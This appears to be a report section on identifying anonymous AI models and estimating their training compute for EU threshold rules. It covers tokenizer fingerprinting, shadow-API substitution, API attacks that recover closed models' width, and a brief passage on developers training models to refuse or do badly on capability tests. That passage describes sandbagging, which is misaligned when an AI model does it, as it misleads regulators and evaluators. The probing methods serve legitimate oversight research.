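If two endpoints use the same tokenizer, subtracting one token count from the other cancels out the prompt's tokens, so the difference is the same for every prompt. This holds if the tokenizer always splits the same text in the same way, the hidden text stays fixed, both endpoints report their counts accurately, and a fixed marker separates the hidden text from the prompt so that no token spans the two. If the difference varies between prompts, either the tokenizers differ or one of these conditions has failed, and the investigator can't claim a match.

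These are Xi's counts for Ox Alpha, taken while it was anonymous, beside those for GLM-5.3-Flash on 27 August, the day after Z.ai named it:

| Prompt | Ox Alpha | GLM-5.3-Flash | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short identity question, Chinese | 102 | 27 | 75 |
| Short identity question, English | 102 | 27 | 75 |
| Long text, Chinese | 198 | 123 | 75 |
| Long text, English | 197 | 122 | 75 |

Comparisons with GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 on 23 August had also given a difference of 75 tokens every time. By the equation above, Ox Alpha's hidden text was 75 tokens longer than the public model's, which would be about the length of a short instruction to keep to the codename. The public model gave identical counts through OpenRouter and Z.ai's own API, so OpenRouter's accounting did not produce the match.

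The converse is not a theorem. A shared tokenizer has to produce a constant difference under those conditions, but two different tokenizers can also produce one by coincidence, especially on short prompts, where there are few places for them to disagree. Xi found three unrelated models that did this:

| Model | Difference on three short prompts | Difference across 20 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 | 75 | 75 |
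| Step-3.7-Flash | 75 | 69 to 77 |
| Hy3 | 72 | 68 to 77 |
| Kimi K3 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 5 |

A tester who used only the short prompts would have accepted five models, three of them wrongly, while the full set left only the two GLM models. This comparison slightly overstates the full set's advantage, because Xi allowed a spread of two tokens on short prompts and none on the full set. An exact rule would have excluded Kimi K3 on the short prompts too, but the other two wrong models, including Step-3.7-Flash, would still have passed.

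Nobody can yet estimate the probability of a coincidental match that persists on long prompts. The small probabilities for each prompt can't simply be multiplied, because many tokenizers share part of their vocabulary, so a pair that agrees on one text is more likely to agree on the next. Xi relies instead on the small record so far, in which the full set rejected all six models from other families that had usable counts.

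The investigator must also decide how to handle unstable token counts before seeing which candidate benefits, because choosing which prompts to drop afterwards could make a poor candidate look good. In a separate run of 16 prompts, Ox Alpha reported 105 tokens for one prompt and then 20 when Xi sent it again. Xi dropped that prompt for every candidate, and GLM matched on the other 15.

Even a perfect tokenizer match identifies only the model family. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3-Flash share a tokenizer, but Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* describes the latter as a largely new design, with a different mix of attention layers (the parts that relate each token to the others) and a built-in component for images. Anyone who downloads a GLM model and trains it further normally keeps its tokenizer, so the match would point to Z.ai even if another company had done most of the work. An operator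 can also falsify the usage figures the test depends on, so investigators combine the test with independent checks.

The same measurement can show when an operator replaces a model without changing its name. Xi simulated this by switching an endpoint from GLM-5.3 to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The difference from a stored GLM-5.3 reference was zero on all five prompts before the switch and ranged from −7 to 23 afterward. A regulator could use the test to check whether the model on sale is still the one it examined.

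### Behaviour, rival theories and the reveal

The last stage of the protocol is to examine the model's behavior. Ox Alpha handled images and video but rejected audio, and its reasoning controls worked like those of GLM models. Xi uses such observations only to support the findings of the earlier stages, and the knowledge tests on Ox Alpha justify that caution.

In a knowledge test, the investigator asks about events of known date, such as the launches of other AI models, to estimate when the training data ends. Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3, but its answers suggested an earlier date than one would expect for that model. A community investigator, A. Shrey, who had sent the model more than 600 requests, concluded from this kind of evidence that it was GLM-5, an older version in the same family. A new version can easily have old knowledge. *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha*, a newsletter item,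 reports that Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by giving GLM-5.2's base model more of the later stages of training. Those stages may add little knowledge of recent events.

Other people misread the tokenizer. The same newsletter reported that Ox Alpha used cl100k_base, a tokenizer OpenAI had published, which turned speculation away from Chinese developers and towards Microsoft's forthcoming MAI 2. *A free AI model is winning over developers* (Constantin, 2026) reported that people had lost confidence in every theory by the evening of 22 August. The newsletter doesn't explain how anyone concluded that the tokenizer was cl100k_base. They may have tested mostly English text, much of which a tokenizer that builds on OpenAI's vocabulary would split in the same way. Long Chinese passages would be more likely to show a difference.

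The developer known as unclecode drew a more careful conclusion. His tool, modelprint, sends nine technical probes to an endpoint, and Ox Alpha matched GLM-5.3 on six of them, including all four token counts. No other developer's best candidate matched more than two of those counts. SiliconANGLE's *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha* (2026) quotes his caveat that matching fingerprints "prove shared infrastructure, not identity", because one laboratory can run two models on the same system. The infrastructure turned out to be Z.ai's, but the model was not GLM-5.3.

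SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai open-sources ‘Ox Alpha’ model as GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026) and TechNode both reported Z.ai's confirmation that Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3-Flash.

| Grade | Xi's files of 23 August | Z.ai's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Zhipu (Z.ai), GLM | Correct |
| Version line | GLM-5.3 | Correct |
| Variant | No prediction | Flash |
| Exact checkpoint | No prediction | Z.ai published the weights |

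The missing variant would have mattered in a legal case. GLM-5.3-Flash has less than half of GLM-5.3's parameters, so an investigator who identified the model only as GLM-5.3 would have used the wrong parameter count to estimate training compute.

The protocol deserves some credit for the correct rows, but this was an easy case. Z.ai had previewed a model anonymously before, had released GLM-5.3 only six days before Ox Alpha appeared, and was already the most popular guess. Correctly picking the most popular guess is weaker evidence for a method than correctly naming a developer nobody had considered, such as Xiaomi in the case of Hunter Alpha. Xi also published no prediction before the announcement and had only dated files on a private computer. The paper now advises investigators to post a cryptographic hash of their conclusion beforehand, which is a short code that would change if anyone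 later altered the text.

The exercise took on the order of a hundred requests, which were free during the preview and would have cost a few cents at the finished model's prices. OpenRouter bans reverse engineering stealth models, which is a bigger obstacle to repeating the exercise than the cost.

### Fingerprints taken from answers

Most academic work on fingerprinting studies the text that models write. This approach needs no token counts and works on a chatbot inside somebody else's product. For example, White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick want to trace the models behind scam chatbots (*Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, 2026).

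LLMmap, the best-known tool, sends eight queries that different models answer differently, but that any one model answers in much the same way whatever its hidden instructions. One of the better queries is "Who created you?", since even a false answer can be characteristic of a model. Others provoke a refusal, whose wording varies between developers, or mix several languages in one sentence. A small neural network turns the eight questions and answers into a list of numbers, which the tool compares with the lists for known models. To train the network, Pasquini and colleagues ran 42 models under many settings and hidden instructions. The tool named the right model 95.3% of the time on settings it had not seen, and about 90% of the time with only three queries.

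That score applies only when the right answer is among the 42. When Pasquini and colleagues left a model out of the training but kept a sample of its answers for comparison, accuracy fell to about 81%. For models missing from both, a separate check for unknown models was about 82% accurate. An anonymous new release is always missing from both, so the best possible result is "unknown", perhaps with a hint about which known model it is related to.

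LLMmap has done worse in later tests. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used it to search for the parent models of 22 suspect models, and it ranked the right parent first in five cases and in the top three in 11. Tracing a modified model to its parent is harder than recognising an unmodified one, so LLMmap's age may explain only part of the drop. Xi tried LLMmap's eight queries three times each on GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash. The wording changed between repeats in 14 of 16 combinations of model and query, and Xi found nothing in the answers that distinguished the two versions. The changed wording proves little, because LLMmap's classifier is designed to handle such variation and Xi did not retrain it on the new models. The failure to distinguish the versions is more serious, although it rests on Xi's reading of the answers rather than on a trained classifier.

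Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, instead asks models trivial questions many times and counts the replies. When asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max replied 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 most often replied 47 and Llama 3.3 most often replied 53. Bruckner asked 165 models on OpenRouter for numbers, colours, animals, cities and similar things in four languages, usually 30 times each. Collecting the replies cost $34.44.

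To compare two models, Bruckner uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their distributions of replies, p and q:

D(p, q) = H((p + q) / 2) − (H(p) + H(q)) / 2

H is the entropy, which measures in bits how spread out the replies are. D is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no reply in common. If one model always replies 42, and another replies 42 half the time and 37 the other half, D is about 0.31. Averaged over all the questions, D was typically 0.14 between two halves of the same model's replies and 0.46 between the replies of two different models.

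Any cut-off between "same" and "different" will miss some true matches and accept some false ones. Bruckner reports that at the cut-off where the two error rates are equal, the test wrongly rejects 7.3% of true matches and wrongly accepts 7.3% of false ones. That is good enough for checking a claim, such as whether an endpoint runs the model named on its label. Finding an unknown model is much harder, because an investigator who compared a new endpoint with 164 wrong candidates at that cut-off would expect about 12 false matches.

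Bruckner's method identified a model's family correctly 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance. It did much better on some families than others, recognising ten of the 12 GLM models and putting no other model in that group. Bruckner left out models whose reasoning users can't switch off, because their replies come after a long hidden calculation. Ox Alpha was one of these models, so the method would not have helped identify it. Many of the most capable models also have reasoning that users can't switch off, which limits the method's use for finding frontier models.

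Heavy retraining can also make a model's replies less like those of the model it was built from. Nvidia built one of its Nemotron models from Llama 3.3, but the Nemotron model's replies were closer to those of Qwen models than to those of any Llama model. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro also grouped with the Qwen models. An analyst relying on this test alone might have wrongly attributed both models to Alibaba, which develops Qwen.

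### Shadow APIs

A model's label can be false even when nobody is trying to hide a new model. Shadow APIs are unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the developers don't offer it. In *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found 17 of them in the code of 187 research papers. They tested eight models on each of three services between September and December 2025, using LLMmap with an updated list of models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed the fingerprint check.

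In seven of those 11 failures, the fingerprint pointed to another model from the same company, for example to Gemini 2.5 Flash where the service advertised Gemini 2.0 Flash, so most of the failures are not evidence of a different developer. Two of the seven pointed to a more expensive model than the one advertised, with GPT-4o in place of GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini. A dishonest reseller would have little reason to make that substitution, so those two are more likely mistakes by the tool.

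Two of the four matches that crossed company lines are hard to believe. At two services, "GPT-5" had the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a model with only nine billion parameters, yet it scored just 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a difficult mathematics competition. Zhang and colleagues note that such a substitution should have produced a far larger gap. Those endpoints differed from the official one in some way, but they probably weren't running GLM-4-9B. In another case, other evidence supports the fingerprint. "GPT-4o mini" at one service looked like Qwen2.5-7B, its score on the same competition was far below the official model's, and a second statistical test also found that its answers differed from the official model's.

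Zhang and colleagues measured error rates on six endpoints they had built themselves. The fingerprinting tool wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. Those rates apply when the true model is on the tool's list. If a service runs a model that isn't on the list, the tool still returns the closest match, which may explain the GLM-4-9B result. The researchers treat a match as evidence of a model's identity, not proof, and make no claim about what the resellers intended.

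An investigator who tests a model through a reseller can identify it correctly and still badly underestimate its capability. All three services passed the fingerprint check for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but through them the model answered only about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% through Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the real model but cut down its reasoning to save money.

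Legitimate hosts also differ from one another. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) introduced the second test that Zhang and colleagues used, which compares a sample of an endpoint's answers with a sample from a trusted copy. Bruckner cites the paper's finding that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models differed from the original. Hosts often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, and that alone can change its answers. Investigators should therefore take reference samples from the developer's own API where they can, and not treat a failed match as evidence of a new model.

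### Products that run on another company's model

In March 2026 the coding-tool company Cursor launched its Composer 2 model without saying that it was built on another company's model. Users noticed references to Kimi, the model family of the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and pressed Cursor for an explanation. eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor then confirmed it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. The leftover name was enough to identify the base model without a statistical fingerprint. Moonshot described the arrangement as an authorised commercial partnership, and Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss".

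A tokenizer test would presumably identify Moonshot as the maker of Composer 2, but that answer would be incomplete. In a post reproduced by Dataconomy, Lee Robinson of Cursor wrote that only about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model came from the base and that Cursor's own training supplied the rest. On that figure, Cursor used about three times as much compute as Moonshot, far above the one-third at which the European Commission treats the modifier as the provider. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) describes the quarter as a share of pretraining, but Robinson's post refers to all the compute behind the final model, which is what the legal test needs. Whether Cursor then owed a notification depends on the total compute.

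By contrast, the legal software company Harvey disclosed that it had adapted its Tenet model from Moonshot's Kimi K3, using roughly 150 Nvidia B300 chips for two months. At the speed assumed earlier for the slightly older B200, that is about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. If Kimi K3 is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a third of its training compute is at least 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, well above what Harvey used, so any duty to notify would stay with Moonshot.

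An investigator can't distinguish these two situations with a tokenizer match, because both products would lead back to Kimi. The investigator has to find out how much training the second company did, and usually only that company knows. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor is now training models from scratch on SpaceX's hardware, so it should have its own watchlist entry.

Some cases remain unconfirmed. The software company Writer markets Palmyra X5 as its own model, but Bruckner found its replies 0.141 away from those of an open Qwen3 model, almost exactly the distance between two samples from a single model. Writer may have trained Palmyra X5 from Qwen, or the endpoint may have been running a different model than Writer intended. Bruckner reports the match as a statistical finding, without accusing anyone. The right follow-up is to ask Writer about it.

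### Big Pickle

Big Pickle had gone unclaimed on OpenCode Zen for more than eight months when Xi last checked, and Xi could complete only the early stages of the protocol on it. The listing gave a context window of 200,000 tokens, which matches GLM-5 and GLM-5.1. GLM-5.2 has a window of a million, so Xi considered it a less likely candidate, though a preview of GLM-5.2 with a smaller window could also match the listing. Xi could not run the tokenizer test because the marketplace did not provide usable token counts, and did not run the behavioural checks. Xi concluded, with low to medium confidence, that GLM-5 and GLM-5.1 were the candidates most consistent with the evidence.

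Even that seems too strong. Z.ai's anonymous preview of GLM-5 appeared on OpenRouter on 6 February 2026, 80 days after Big Pickle appeared. If Big Pickle was GLM-5, either Z.ai offered it on another marketplace that much earlier, or the operator later changed the model behind the name. Both are possible. But an older model with the same context window would fit the date better, and Xi's shortlist contains no GLM model from before 2026. A context window of 200,000 tokens is also too common to identify the developer.

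A classifier such as LLMmap in its basic form would still name a model for Big Pickle, because it has to choose one from its list. Xi's protocol allows the answer "cannot attribute", which Xi gave for Aurora because its 128,000-token context window was too common to help identify it. That is also the better answer for Big Pickle, as long as the investigator records which candidates remain, the evidence against each, and why the tests stopped. Xi deposited such a record on 24 August, so anyone can score it if the developer ever comes forward, but a regulator that needs an answer sooner should ask OpenCode.

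## Estimating whether a model is over the legal threshold

Once Z.ai had claimed Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash, everyone knew who had made it, but outsiders still couldn't tell whether the EU's duty to notify applied. That depends on training compute. Z.ai released the weights, so anyone can see that the model uses 18 billion parameters for each token, but weights don't reveal how many tokens a developer trained on. The formula 6 × P × D gives very different totals depending on that number. The token counts below are assumptions:

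| Training tokens (assumed) | Training compute | Share of the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion | 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 16% |
| 30 trillion | 3.2 × 10^24 | 32% |
| 60 trillion | 6.5 × 10^24 | 65% |
| 100 trillion | 1.1 × 10^25 | 108% |

GLM-5.3-Flash would reach the threshold of 10^25 FLOP if it were pre-trained on about 93 trillion tokens, roughly six times what DeepSeek used for V3 in 2024. Training sets have probably grown since then, but 93 trillion tokens would still be a lot, so pre-training alone probably didn't take the model over the threshold.

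The later stages of training count too, so even a leaked pre-training token count might not show whether GLM-5.3-Flash is over the threshold. If Z.ai used 30 trillion tokens for pre-training, the later stages would have to use about twice as much compute as pre-training to bring the total to 10^25. Cursor said it used about three times as much compute on Composer 2 as had gone into the base model. At that ratio, GLM-5.3-Flash would total 1.3 × 10^25. The ratio may not carry over to Z.ai, because Cursor was turning another company's model into a specialised coding tool.

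And this is a favourable case, because P is public. For a closed model the analyst has to estimate P as well.

### Speed and price

A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chips have to read all the active parameters from memory. This limits how fast a single user can receive an answer:

tokens per second ≤ n × W / (A × b)

A model that generates one token per pass can produce at most nW/(Ab) tokens a second in a single answer, where n is the number of chips sharing the work, W is the number of bytes each chip can read per second, A is the number of active parameters and b is the number of bytes that store each parameter. An H100 reads about 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so at one byte per parameter, one chip can run a model with 18 billion active parameters at up to 186 tokens a second. Eight chips that shared the work perfectly could run a model with 144 billion active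 parameters at the same speed, and someone timing the answers from outside couldn't tell the two models apart. Operators can also exceed the limit by using a small model to draft several tokens, which the large model then checks in a single pass.

Price is a weaker clue. Larger models cost more to run, so a very low price suggests a small A, but an operator can sell at a loss or charge many times its costs. Stealth models are usually free, so their price gives no information about A. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, puts the uncertainty of estimates from speed and price at a factor of two or more, because both depend on the operator's hardware and on how many users it serves at once.

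The delay before the first token can also help indicate a model's size, because it depends on how much arithmetic the model does on the prompt, but that relationship varies with the model's design. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, a September 2026 study found that this delay grew with the square of the prompt's length for two GPT-5.6 models and almost in proportion to it for Claude 5. A timing formula fitted to one design could therefore give badly wrong estimates for the other.

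### The width leak of 2024 and its successor

For a short time, outsiders could measure a closed model's hidden dimension, or width, exactly. This is the length, d, of the list of numbers that holds the model's working state before it chooses each token. The model multiplies that list by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000 of them. Because each prompt's scores come from only d numbers, a table of the full scores for many prompts, with one row per prompt, has at most d linearly independent rows, and an investigator can find d by counting them.

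In 2024 two teams, led by Carlini and by Finlayson, used this to recover the width of commercial models. The APIs didn't return full scores, but some had a logit bias setting that let customers raise or lower the score of a chosen token. The researchers could reconstruct the missing scores by lowering the score of one token after another and recording how the probability of the top token changed. Most providers have since restricted the bias setting and now show only the probability of the token the model produced, which stops the original attack.

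A model's width alone is not enough to estimate its compute. An ordinary dense model has roughly 12 × L × d² parameters, where L is the number of layers and d is the width, so a model with a width of 8,192 has about 64 billion parameters with 80 layers and about 32 billion with 40. The formula does not hold for models that use only some of their parameters for each token.

*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way around the new restrictions. The researchers feed the model prompts that make the next token hard to predict, such as mixtures of emoji, Braille and Arabic. With enough samples, the same tokens turn up under every prompt, each with its probability, so the researchers can again count independent rows to find the model's width. They then combine the width with response times to estimate the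 number of layers and the total parameters.

On 32 open models, the estimated width was off by 23% on average and exactly right for four. For models above three billion parameters, the estimated parameter count was off by about 53%, assuming the width estimate was accurate. The method also needs more than 200 billion tokens per model. At an assumed $1 per million tokens, that costs over $200,000, and almost all operators would notice the traffic.

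### What a model has memorised

A cheaper approach relies on the fact that facts take up room. A model can work out a sum it has never seen, but it can't work out the year a small museum opened, so it either stored the year in its parameters or has to guess. Li compiled 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, many of them about founding years or little-cited computer scientists, and calibrated the scores on 93 open models of known size. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 15.9 percentage points, which gives a simple rule for comparing two models:

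size of X / size of Y = 10^((score of X − score of Y) / 15.9)

The rule works for typical models but can be badly wrong for unusual ones. Based on their scores, Li's method would put Meta's Llama 4 Scout at about 18 billion parameters instead of 109 billion, and a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model at about 490 billion. Refusals are a particular problem because a model gets no credit for facts it declines to give. Li's estimates for Claude Opus fall from about 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8. Li attributes the fall to the newer version refusing more often and treats such figures as lower bounds.

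*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates a model's size from how well it recalls famous texts instead of obscure facts. Each prompt gives the model a few words from *Alice in Wonderland*, the Bible or one of 35 other well-known works, and the model has to predict the next word. Every developer's training data should contain these texts, so differences in recall should mostly reflect size. Testing one model takes 123,000 prompts. Like Bruckner's test, the method works only on models whose reasoning users can switch off.

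| Test on models of known size | What it estimates | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Ellis and colleagues, 32 open models | Total parameters, above 3 billion | About 53% on average, given an accurate width |
| Li, 93 open models | Total parameters | Half within 1.48×, 72% within 2×, 90% interval of about 3.2× either way |
| Nikolić, 19 dense models | Total parameters | All within 2× |
| Nikolić, 16 models that use part of their parameters per token | A lower bound on total parameters | Always valid, but only 11% to 86% of the true size |

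Nikolić's bound for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, the finished version of Hunter Alpha, was 111 billion parameters, about 11% of the true figure of a trillion.

The two memory tests can also give very different sizes for closed models. For GPT-4.1, Nikolić's curve gives 122 billion parameters and Li's gives 2.2 trillion, 18 times as many. Nikolić claims only that GPT-4.1 has at least 111 billion, so the results don't strictly contradict each other. But an analyst who used either central figure as P could be off by a factor of ten.

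Another drawback of both tests is that they measure total parameters, while the compute formula needs active ones. Li found that total parameters predicted a model's knowledge much better than active parameters did. The ratio of total to active parameters varies a lot between models. Among those Nikolić tested, one ERNIE 4.5 model has 300 billion total parameters and 47 billion active ones, a ratio of about 6, while a Qwen3-Next model has 80 billion and 3 billion, a ratio of about 27.

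Suppose a memory test estimates that an anonymous model has one trillion parameters. With a middle ratio of 13 total parameters to each active one, and an assumed 30 trillion training tokens, its training compute is about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The test can be wrong by a factor of 3.2. If we assume that the ratio and the token count can each be wrong by a factor of two, and that the three errors are independent, the combined error is about a factor of 4.6 either way, giving a range of 3 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^25 FLOP. This range includes the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the analyst would not know whether the model was over it.

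### From test scores to compute

Another method estimates training compute from benchmark scores, without parameter or token counts. Models trained with more compute generally score higher, so an analyst can fit a curve to the scores of models with known compute and read off the compute that matches another model's score. Epoch AI does this separately for each benchmark and takes the median of the estimates. To check the method, it left out models with known compute one at a time and estimated their compute from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0.

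The errors near the threshold are more worrying than the average error. Two models in that check had true totals below 10^25, at 7.9 × 10^24 for Qwen2.5-72B and 6.3 × 10^24 for a member of the Llama 3 family. The method put both above the threshold, at 1.5 × 10^25 and 2.0 × 10^25. An investigator relying on it would have wrongly suspected two developers of exceeding the threshold, though two cases are too few to estimate an error rate.

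The method is also likely to overestimate compute for newer models, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same resources. Li found that scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose by about two points a month for models of the same size. On a curve fitted to 2024 models, that progress would look like extra compute. For this reason Epoch AI did not apply the method to Gemini 2.0 Pro. It also left out reasoning models such as o1, whose scores depend partly on how long they work on an answer. Many of the leading models now reason before they answer, so the method no longer suits them.

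### Epoch AI's database

Epoch AI has the best public collection of compute estimates. Its *AI scaling* lists a database update on 24 November 2026 and a size of over 3,700 models. According to its *Estimation*, the database uses the developer's reported compute when there is one. Otherwise, researchers count operations from the model's design and training data. If they lack those details, they multiply the number of chips by the training time, and if hardware details are also scarce, they use benchmark scores.

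They prefer counting operations because the hardware method usually relies on an assumed utilisation, typically 30% to 50%. *Thomson* (2026), a developer's technical report, applies the European Commission's two formulas to the developer's own models. It estimates 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP for the larger model, using utilisation measured while training the smaller one. Assuming 30% throughout would have given less than half as much. Both figures are far below the 10^25 threshold, but for a model near it, the choice of utilisation would determine whether the estimate is above or below.

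Each entry also carries a grade, which Epoch AI defines as a 90% interval. "Confident" means within a factor of three, "likely" within a factor of ten and "speculative" within a factor of 31. For the whole interval to lie above the EU threshold, a confident estimate must be at least 3 × 10^25, a likely one at least 10^26 and a speculative one at least 3.1 × 10^26.

Epoch AI's published list of models at or above 10^25 FLOP has 33 entries and ends in mid-2025. Epoch AI classifies nine of the estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. If "high-precision" corresponds to "confident", only four of the nine reach 3 × 10^25 FLOP: Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Behemoth, Grok-2 and Grok-3. Epoch AI had years of data, and the threshold had just become law, but it still couldn't rule out another 22 models that it thought were below 10^25 FLOP.

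Two models on the list have estimates above New York's threshold of 10^26. Grok-3 is estimated at 4.6 × 10^26 and Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, though the Claude Opus 4 estimate is speculative. Epoch AI has since named Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, as the largest known training run.

The present totals must be higher, but how much higher can only be forecast. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a cautious figure of 10 and an aggressive figure of 80. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's projection covers only models that become public, so it can't be used to estimate how many secret ones exist.

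Anyone citing Epoch AI's database in a legal argument should also check what each figure includes, because the database records fine-tuning compute in a separate column, whereas the EU's total includes it.

### Ability that training compute doesn't explain

Even a perfect compute figure would be an uncertain guide to what a model can do. Grok 4 had more pre-training data than any earlier model, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. For a search, it matters more that a very capable model can be legally below the threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four ways to achieve this, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model that has already had some training, and using unusually large amounts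 of computation when the model answers.

The EU counts these sources of ability differently:

| Source of ability | Does it count towards 10^25? | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Yes | Sometimes the parameters, rarely the tokens |
| Writing private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes | Almost nothing |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes | Almost nothing |
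| Training a larger model whose outputs the developer then used | The developer may leave it out | Sometimes shared mistakes |
| Computation at answer time | No | Delays and, on some APIs, token counts |

Distillation opens the widest gap between the compute that legally counts and the compute a model depends on. When a "student" model is trained on a parent model's outputs, only the compute used to produce those outputs has to count towards the student's total, even if training the parent took ten times the threshold. If the parent has 40 billion active parameters and writes ten trillion tokens (both figures assumed), producing them takes about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, at two operations per parameter for each token. That is about a twelfth of the threshold.

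*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, interprets the guidelines differently. It describes them as also counting the original model's compute for distilled variants, at least when deciding whether a variant is a general-purpose model. If the Commission applied that reading to the 10^25 threshold, a student trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP from a parent trained with 3 × 10^25 would be over it. An investigator whose case depends on distillation should give the totals with and without the parent's compute.

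Shared mistakes can reveal distillation. When two unrelated models get an obscure fact wrong, they almost never give the same wrong answer, but versions built on the same weights do so 30% to 55% of the time. Li found that Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 shared between 36% and 50% of its wrong answers with each of four models from other companies, including GPT-4o, and suggests that Baidu trained it on a mixture of other models' outputs. The counts are small for many pairs, though. GPT-5 and Grok-4 shared 38% (eight answers out of 21), and Li doesn't rule out an innocent explanation.

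Reinforcement learning counts towards the EU total, but outsiders have even less evidence for estimating how much computation it used. The model attempts a task many times, and the training procedure reinforces the attempts that succeed. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* summarises the rule as covering all computation that contributes directly to updating the parameters, including data generation and fine-tuning. The model's failed attempts presumably count too, as discarded synthetic data does. A published count of pre-training tokens doesn't include any of this computation, so an estimate based on 6 × P × D alone will be too low for a model with a long reinforcement learning stage.

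Computation at answer time doesn't count toward the threshold, but it can make the same weights look like a much larger model. With reasoning switched on, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 17.3 points higher on Li's questions, equivalent to having 12 times as many parameters by the rule above. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 11 points lower with reasoning on, which would make it look five times smaller. Li found an average gain of only 2.3 points across 30 models, but an analyst testing a single anonymous model can't know whether it is an average case. Systems that combine several models, as Union Alpha may do, present the same problem.

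### Would a capability test be easier to check?

Errors this large are a reason to consider replacing the compute threshold with a test of what the model can do. An outsider with access to a model can test it on the day it is released, without knowing its size, its training data or even its developer. The test would catch a capable distilled model trained with less than 10^25 operations, and would not flag a large model that performs poorly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that compute thresholds depend on figures that developers report themselves.

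Article 51 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk, regardless of its training compute, if its capabilities or impact match those of systemic-risk models. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that ESM3, a biology model trained with about 10^24 FLOP, qualifies on these grounds.

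But a developer that wants to stay under a capability threshold can train its model to refuse or do badly on the relevant questions. The Claude Opus estimates show how far refusals can shift a result even when the developer doesn't intend to deceive. A high score can mislead too, because the model may have seen the test during training or had an unusual amount of time to answer. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, write that the science of such evaluations is still in its early stages and that the examiner has to be sure of testing the right model. An outsider using an API usually isn't sure of that. As cheaper models improve, a fixed pass mark would also cover more of them each year.

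Compute can be estimated before there is a model to examine, which matters because the EU's deadline can pass that early. Compute also leaves traces in filings and contracts, even when a model is used only internally and no outsider can test it.

Outsiders could check a capability threshold more easily than a compute threshold for models that anyone can query, but they couldn't check it at all for other models. A strong score from a model whose training compute is unknown is also a good reason to ask its developer for the total, even though the score can't supply it. The Commission seems set on keeping compute as its main criterion for now. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note from early 2026 made a review of the compute threshold a priority for the year and postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk.

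## Looking for models that never leave the company

Leaderboards and API tests work only if outsiders can use the model. An internal-only model has no codename in a catalogue, no votes on a comparison site and no token counts to compare. The remaining evidence comes from the company's buildings, electricity, staff, suppliers and spending, and from any results that its released models probably couldn't have produced.

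At a well-known laboratory, investigators can assume that some unreleased model exists, because every model spends weeks or months inside the company before launch. They need to learn how large it is and whether any law applies to it. They can't determine this from the spending check described earlier, because a company the size of OpenAI always has enough spending left over for dozens of hidden models. A covert project is even harder to investigate, because even the developer is unknown.

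### How far the law reaches internal use

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the EU, California and New York rules as they stood in January 2026, along with a bill in the US Congress. It finds three gaps in each. It is unclear when internal use triggers a duty, the rules assess models at set moments although internal models change constantly, and regulators can't find out for themselves what a company runs internally.

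The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply once a provider places the model on the market. For AI systems, meaning products or tools built around a model, the Act also covers "putting into service", which includes a company's own use. According to Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, a model counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Staff rarely use a model on its own, because the company normally connects it to code, tools and servers. On Kwon and Casper's reading, the Act would cover most models in regular internal use.

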